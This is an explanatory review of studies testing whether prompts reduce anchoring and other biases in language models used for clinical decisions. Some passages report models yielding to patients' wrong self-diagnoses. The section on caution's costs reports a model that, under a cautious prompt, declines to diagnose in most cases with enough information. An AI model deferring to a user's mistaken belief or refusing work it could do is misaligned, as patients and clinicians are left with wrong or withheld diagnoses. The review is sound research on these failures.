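Two physicians who co-wrote the paper compared 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from the new method and one from step-by-step reasoning. In each pair, the two diagnoses were either both right or both wrong, so the physicians could not prefer an explanation just because its diagnosis was correct. They trusted the new method's explanation more in 66.7% of comparisons and the step-by-step explanation more in 16.7%. They described the new method's explanations as more concise and better at ruling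 out alternatives. The two formats probably look different enough for the physicians to have guessed which method produced each explanation.

The physicians also marked three kinds of error that the researchers relate to anchoring:

| Error | New method | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out relevant information | 4 | 3 |
| Investigating too much | 1 | 0 |
| Blaming the wrong cause | 4 | 7 |
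| Total | 9 | 10 |

The totals are nearly the same. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a real reduction, but the physicians seem to have preferred the new explanations more for their clarity than for any lack of anchoring.

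## The case that prompts alone do not remove the bias

Sceptics accept that a prompt can change what a model writes, but doubt that it changes how the model weighs evidence. The reasoning may look better while the error remains. A prompt that does lower inflated estimates will probably also lower some that were already right, because whoever writes a general instruction doesn't know which patients the model will misjudge.

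### An early test with anchors

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested several prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The questions came from a forecasting game and asked, for example, what the temperature in a city would be on Sunday. For 12 of the questions, the model also read either a low or a high prediction from someone the researchers treated as an expert. The prompts told the model to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to review its own answer. None of them clearly reduced the anchoring. On one question, the low and high predictions were 16 units apart. GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 units apart without any of these prompts and 15.6 apart when the prompt told it to ignore the prediction.

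Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better, but only for the eight questions where one prediction was above the answer it gave with no prediction and the other was below it. On one of these, GPT-4 answered 68 with no prediction, about 61 or 76 when it reasoned step by step from a single prediction, depending on which it saw, and 68.5 with both. On a question where both predictions were too high, it answered 6 with no prediction, 9 or about 12 with one, and 10 with both. Considering evidence for and against a conclusion may have the same limitation, because two influences cancel out only if they pull in opposite directions from the right answer.

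Lou and Sun compared GPT-4's anchored answers with its unanchored ones, not with actual outcomes. Moving towards an expert's forecast can be sensible, so some of the shift they measured may have been reasonable.

### Patients who insist on their own diagnosis

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (June 2026) tested prompts against a more persistent source of bias. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in 1,273 cases from the American medical licensing exam. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the exam's wrong answers, usually the one GPT-4o-mini had rated most plausible, and emphasized whatever supported it. The conversation still included the facts against that answer, but the patient played them down.

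The models could not see the written case. After three rounds of conversation, each had to choose one of four answers by letter, without explanation. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. All were less accurate with the biased patient, with drops ranging from 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 39.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the errors had been random, a third of them would have matched the patient's belief. The actual share was 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the patient was steering the models toward that belief.

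The researchers then tried three prompts with the biased patient. One told the model to look for bias in what the patient said, another to consider all relevant medical aspects, and the third to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Standard patient | Biased patient | Look for bias | Consider everything | Separate facts from opinions |
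|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 33.0 |

Only the instruction to consider everything helped all six models. It restored just over half of the lost accuracy in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 11% to 28% in the other four. Telling models to look for bias made two of them worse, and telling them to separate facts from opinions made four worse. The researchers suggest that the bias was hard to detect because the patient mixed it with medically plausible symptoms. Making the models' output less random did not help, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by a further 13.3 points.

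These results are good evidence that short instructions protected the models of 2024 only weakly. They are less informative about a two-sided prompt, because the models had to give their final answer as a single letter and could not set out the evidence just before choosing. The researchers also report results for the three prompts only with the biased patient, so the instruction to consider everything may have improved exam performance in general, and any harm the prompts did in ordinary consultations would not show.

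### Handing the decision to a second model

The same study also tested adding a second model as a remedy, instead of changing the prompt's wording. The first model talked to the patient, and then o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, read the whole conversation and chose the answer. With the biased patient, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models, which restored about 90% to 140% of the accuracy they had lost. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.8%.

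A recovery above 100% is a sign that the measure includes something besides resistance to bias. o1-mini was better at the exam than most of the first models, so it also raised accuracy with the standard patient. A better test of resistance is the gap between the two kinds of patient:

| Model that talked to the patient | Gap when it also decided | Gap when o1-mini decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5 points | 12.4 points |
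| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |

By this measure, the second model roughly halved the effect of the bias in the weaker models but increased it in GPT-4o. When o1-mini both talked to the patient and made the decision, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%, so it was more vulnerable to the bias when it read another model's conversation. The researchers think that biased framing remains in the record, and that weaker models reinforce it while they take the history.

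Much of the benefit thus came from using a stronger model, which was still exposed to the bias. A hospital could also remove the patient's theory from the record before the second model reads it, but this would be hard because the patient's emphasis affects the whole account.

### Instructions about how to reason

A prompt can also specify the steps a model should follow. Srirag and colleagues tried this on their emergency conversations, in which models had relied too heavily on the chief complaint. Their planning prompt told each model to identify the complaint, extract the vital signs, warning signs, comorbidities and medication, and then apply the triage rules. They also tested extended reasoning and a majority vote of five answers. Four of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, did worse under all three strategies than with the plain prompt. The other two, both small,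 gained slightly from one strategy each. No strategy made the grades improve as the conversation went on.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the sceptics' claim that a model can collect the right facts and still judge them badly. But the planning prompt was one-sided because it told the model to extract high-risk features and choose the most urgent grade that fitted. It also required the answer in a fixed one-line format, so some models may never have written out the steps.

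The psychiatric audit, *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (April 2026), compared styles of reasoning more directly. The researchers created 50 artificial patients, each with 15 relevant facts, and added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini scored each version five times under four prompts. For each patient, the researchers calculated:

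instability = | average risk score with the extra facts − average risk score without them |

Of the four prompts, one was neutral, one called for formal logic and causal relationships, one stressed the human consequences, and one told the model to act as a clinical expert. Scores were most stable under the clinical prompt and least stable under the logical one. By the researchers' own significance threshold, the logical prompt differed from the neutral one in three of the four models, and the clinical prompt differed from it in none. The evidence that the logical prompt made scores less stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the clinical prompt made them more stable.

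The researchers suggest that the logical prompt did harm because it made the models put a number on every fact, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the clinical prompt also required the contributions to add up exactly. Still, the models' explanations show a danger in asking for complete lists. In various answers, a driving licence added 0.5 to the risk score, being bilingual subtracted 0.5, and donating blood subtracted 0.2, each with a medical-sounding reason. A model that has to find facts on both sides of a surgical risk might treat equally trivial details as evidence.

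Other instructions tell a model to disregard something. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, took 300 exam cases, each written in three patient voices with the same correct answer. In August 2026 they reported results for three small Qwen2.5 models, a family first released in 2024. The bias-aware prompt told the models to focus on clinical evidence and ignore writing style and background unless clinically relevant. The last two columns show how often a model was right for one voice and wrong for another:

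| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, bias-aware prompt | Mixed results, plain prompt | Mixed results, bias-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.4% | 39.9% | 36.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 48.6% | 42.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.3% | 56.2% | 32.0% | 31.7% |

None of the changes in accuracy was significant. The smallest model's rise in mixed results partly reflects the measure rather than harm from the instruction, because a case that goes from three wrong answers to one right and two wrong counts as newly inconsistent. The share of cases in which that model gave the same wrong answer to all three voices fell by 5.7 points. Models this small are also a poor guide to how well current models can use an instruction.

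Rewriting the record can fail too. Huang, Zhou and colleagues told models to replace stigmatizing language in a clinical note with neutral wording before deciding on care. This worked less well than asking for step-by-step reasoning, apparently because the models had trouble identifying the stigmatizing phrases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias, but the models' decisions still got worse as the researchers added more of those phrases.

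Another approach is to have a model consider several answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared a single estimate with five weighted ones in models that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as worth noticing, and it was an increase in error in the open model gpt-oss-120b. In a later experiment, asking for the weights raised the average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 percentage points.

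### Overcorrection

A prompt that reduces one error can create another. Suppose an instruction to be balanced moves every estimate halfway towards 30%. A patient whose true risk is 20% had an estimate of 40%, and another patient's 60% was exactly right:

| | True risk | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated patient | 20% | 40% | 35% | 20 points | 15 points |
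| Correctly rated patient | 60% | 60% | 45% | 0 points | 15 points |

The first patient's estimate improves by 5 points and the second's gets worse by 15. The instruction reduces the average error only if more than three patients are like the first for each one like the second. The second patient may also be harmed more by the error, if an estimate of 45% leads the hospital not to book an intensive care bed.

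The usual test for anchoring would still show an improvement. In the earlier example, a model put the pancreatic patient's risk at 18% after seeing a colleague's low figure and at 30% after seeing a high one, for an anchoring index of 0.30. Moving both estimates halfway to 30% gives 24% and 30%, and the index falls to 0.15. The bias appears to have halved, but one estimate hasn't changed and the other is further from his true risk of 4%.

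Real models can show a similar pattern. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave the pre-2026 models GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the model gave when the text left out race and gender. Without instructions, GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blinded answers by an average of 3.85 log-odds. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the difference to 4.64, and telling it to answer as if it did not know them increased it to 9.24.

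The instructions reduced the average bias between groups, so by that measure alone they were partly successful. In one scholarship case, however, GPT-4.1 favoured men at first, then favoured women by a larger margin when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

The successful method let the model consult a fresh copy of itself that had not been given the race or gender. Doctors could use it to keep a colleague's guess or a label such as "frequent attender" from a model. They can't withhold the operation or the comorbidities, because a sound estimate depends on both.

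Instructions can also reduce one bias and worsen another. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Debiasing prompts made the models much less likely to favour whichever survey option came first, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgement tasks that included anchoring.

### What caution costs

A prompt that makes a model more careful may also make it less useful. In July 2026, Afrasyab measured both effects in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*. The prompt told a model to list the evidence present and the evidence missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it was not. Four models answered the same 300 items with this prompt and with a standard one. Many of the items lacked important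 details.

The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, which roughly means a definite recommendation without enough information. GPT-5.4-nano, acting as judge, found it in 49.3% of answers to the standard prompt and 24.7% of answers to the new one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and found a reduction about half as large, 13.1 points. Clinicians who did not know which prompt had produced each answer then reviewed a sample of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe. The two clinicians whose ratings were reliable agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 answers they could judge. The improvement was therefore real, but probably closer to 13.1 points.

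The cost appeared in cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis:

| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, by GPT-5.4-nano's count | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | −58 points |

Across all the models, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, but this overstates the typical fall. The four falls in the table average 19 points, so the overall fall could reach 30 only if Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for more than 40% of the cases. Gemini declined to give a diagnosis in 82% of these cases, up from 18%. Only GPT-5.4-mini scored the diagnoses, and no clinician checked its scores.

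The answers also give some support to the view that prompts change wording more than judgement. The share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%, but the share that identified the evidence Afrasyab had removed rose only from 8.3% to 19.4%. The prompt apparently led many models to ask for something without identifying what the case lacked.

### The reply from those who favour prompting

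Supporters of prompting can answer that most of the failed prompts were not two-sided, so they did not make a model write down the evidence it had neglected. In the consultations with biased patients, only the broadest instruction helped every model, even though the models could not explain their final answers. In the psychiatric audit, models were instructed to leave out baseline risk, whereas a good prompt for surgical risk would start from it.

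Some results do favour prompting. Jhang found that a short prompt to work through the arithmetic brought answers to base-rate problems close to the correct values. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, a 2025 comparison of several models, a prompt to reflect on their own thinking improved clinical reasoning scores by 13.0%, and a prompt that put safety first reduced critical safety concerns by 45%. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* suggests that step-by-step reasoning may reduce differences by race and sex without affecting accuracy.

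The most persuasive argument for prompting is that a remedy can be worth using even if it doesn't remove the bias. A prompt costs almost nothing, and with GPT-5.5 the evidence-sufficiency prompt made answers safer while reducing correct diagnoses by about 2 points. But the same prompt made Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly useless for diagnosis, which is a reason to test a prompt on the model a hospital intends to use. In the 2025 comparison, the gains from prompting are described as marginal. Better models may also reduce the need for prompts. With no special instruction, o1-mini lost only 2.1 points when the patient was biased, and Jhang cites Takenami and colleagues, who found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations.

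### Controls for a fair test

Afrasyab's trial shows why researchers should compare a two-sided prompt with another of similar length. On a subset of the items, the standard prompt led to unsafe overconfidence in 46.7% of answers. The evidence-sufficiency prompt lowered this to 22.9%, and a prompt with the same four headings but no instruction to hold back lowered it to 37.7%. More than a third of the reduction came from the structure alone.

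Researchers should also reverse the order of the two sides. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that the order of presentation determined 30% to 66% of their models' choices in paired comparisons. If a model estimates the pancreatic patient's risk at 9% when it lists the dangers last and at 5% when it lists them first, the average of 7% would hide a four-point difference, which is as large as his true risk.

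Each version also needs repeated runs. In Afrasyab's trial, all five runs of an item received the same safety label only 68% of the time. Random variation can look like bias. If a model's risk scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five runs will differ by about 2 points on average, even if the added facts have no effect. The psychiatric audit used averages of five runs and ignored the direction of each change, so some of the instability it measured could be random variation.

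The test cases must include some in which the first impression is right. In the simulated consultations, the biased patient was always wrong, so a model that automatically rejected whatever the patient believed would have looked more resistant to bias. Real patients are sometimes right about their illness, and some major operations are dangerous. Researchers should report how many wrong answers a prompt corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports both for a method that alters a model's internal signals. The method corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that biased cues had caused and preserved at least 90% of the correct answers. Without such a limit, the losses can be considerable. In *Self-Debias* (2026), simply telling Llama-3.1-8B to correct itself lowered its scores by an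 average of 9.5 points across a set of benchmarks.

Finally, researchers should score the estimates against what happened to the patients. A common method is to count a death as 1 and a survival as 0, and to square the difference between the estimate and the outcome. For a patient with true risk p and an estimate of q, the expected score is:

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. The first part is the same for every forecaster, and the second is the penalty for a wrong estimate. In the overcorrection example, the penalty for the overrated patient's estimate falls from 0.04 to 0.0225, while the penalty for the correctly rated patient's rises from 0 to 0.0225. With equal numbers of each, the average penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.0225, so the prompt has made the forecasts slightly worse.

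A study would need more than 7,000 patients for the 95% confidence interval around such a small average difference to exclude zero. But if researchers grouped patients by the model's original estimate, they would need only about 20 patients with estimates of 40% to detect the improvement and about 165 with estimates of 60% to detect the harm.
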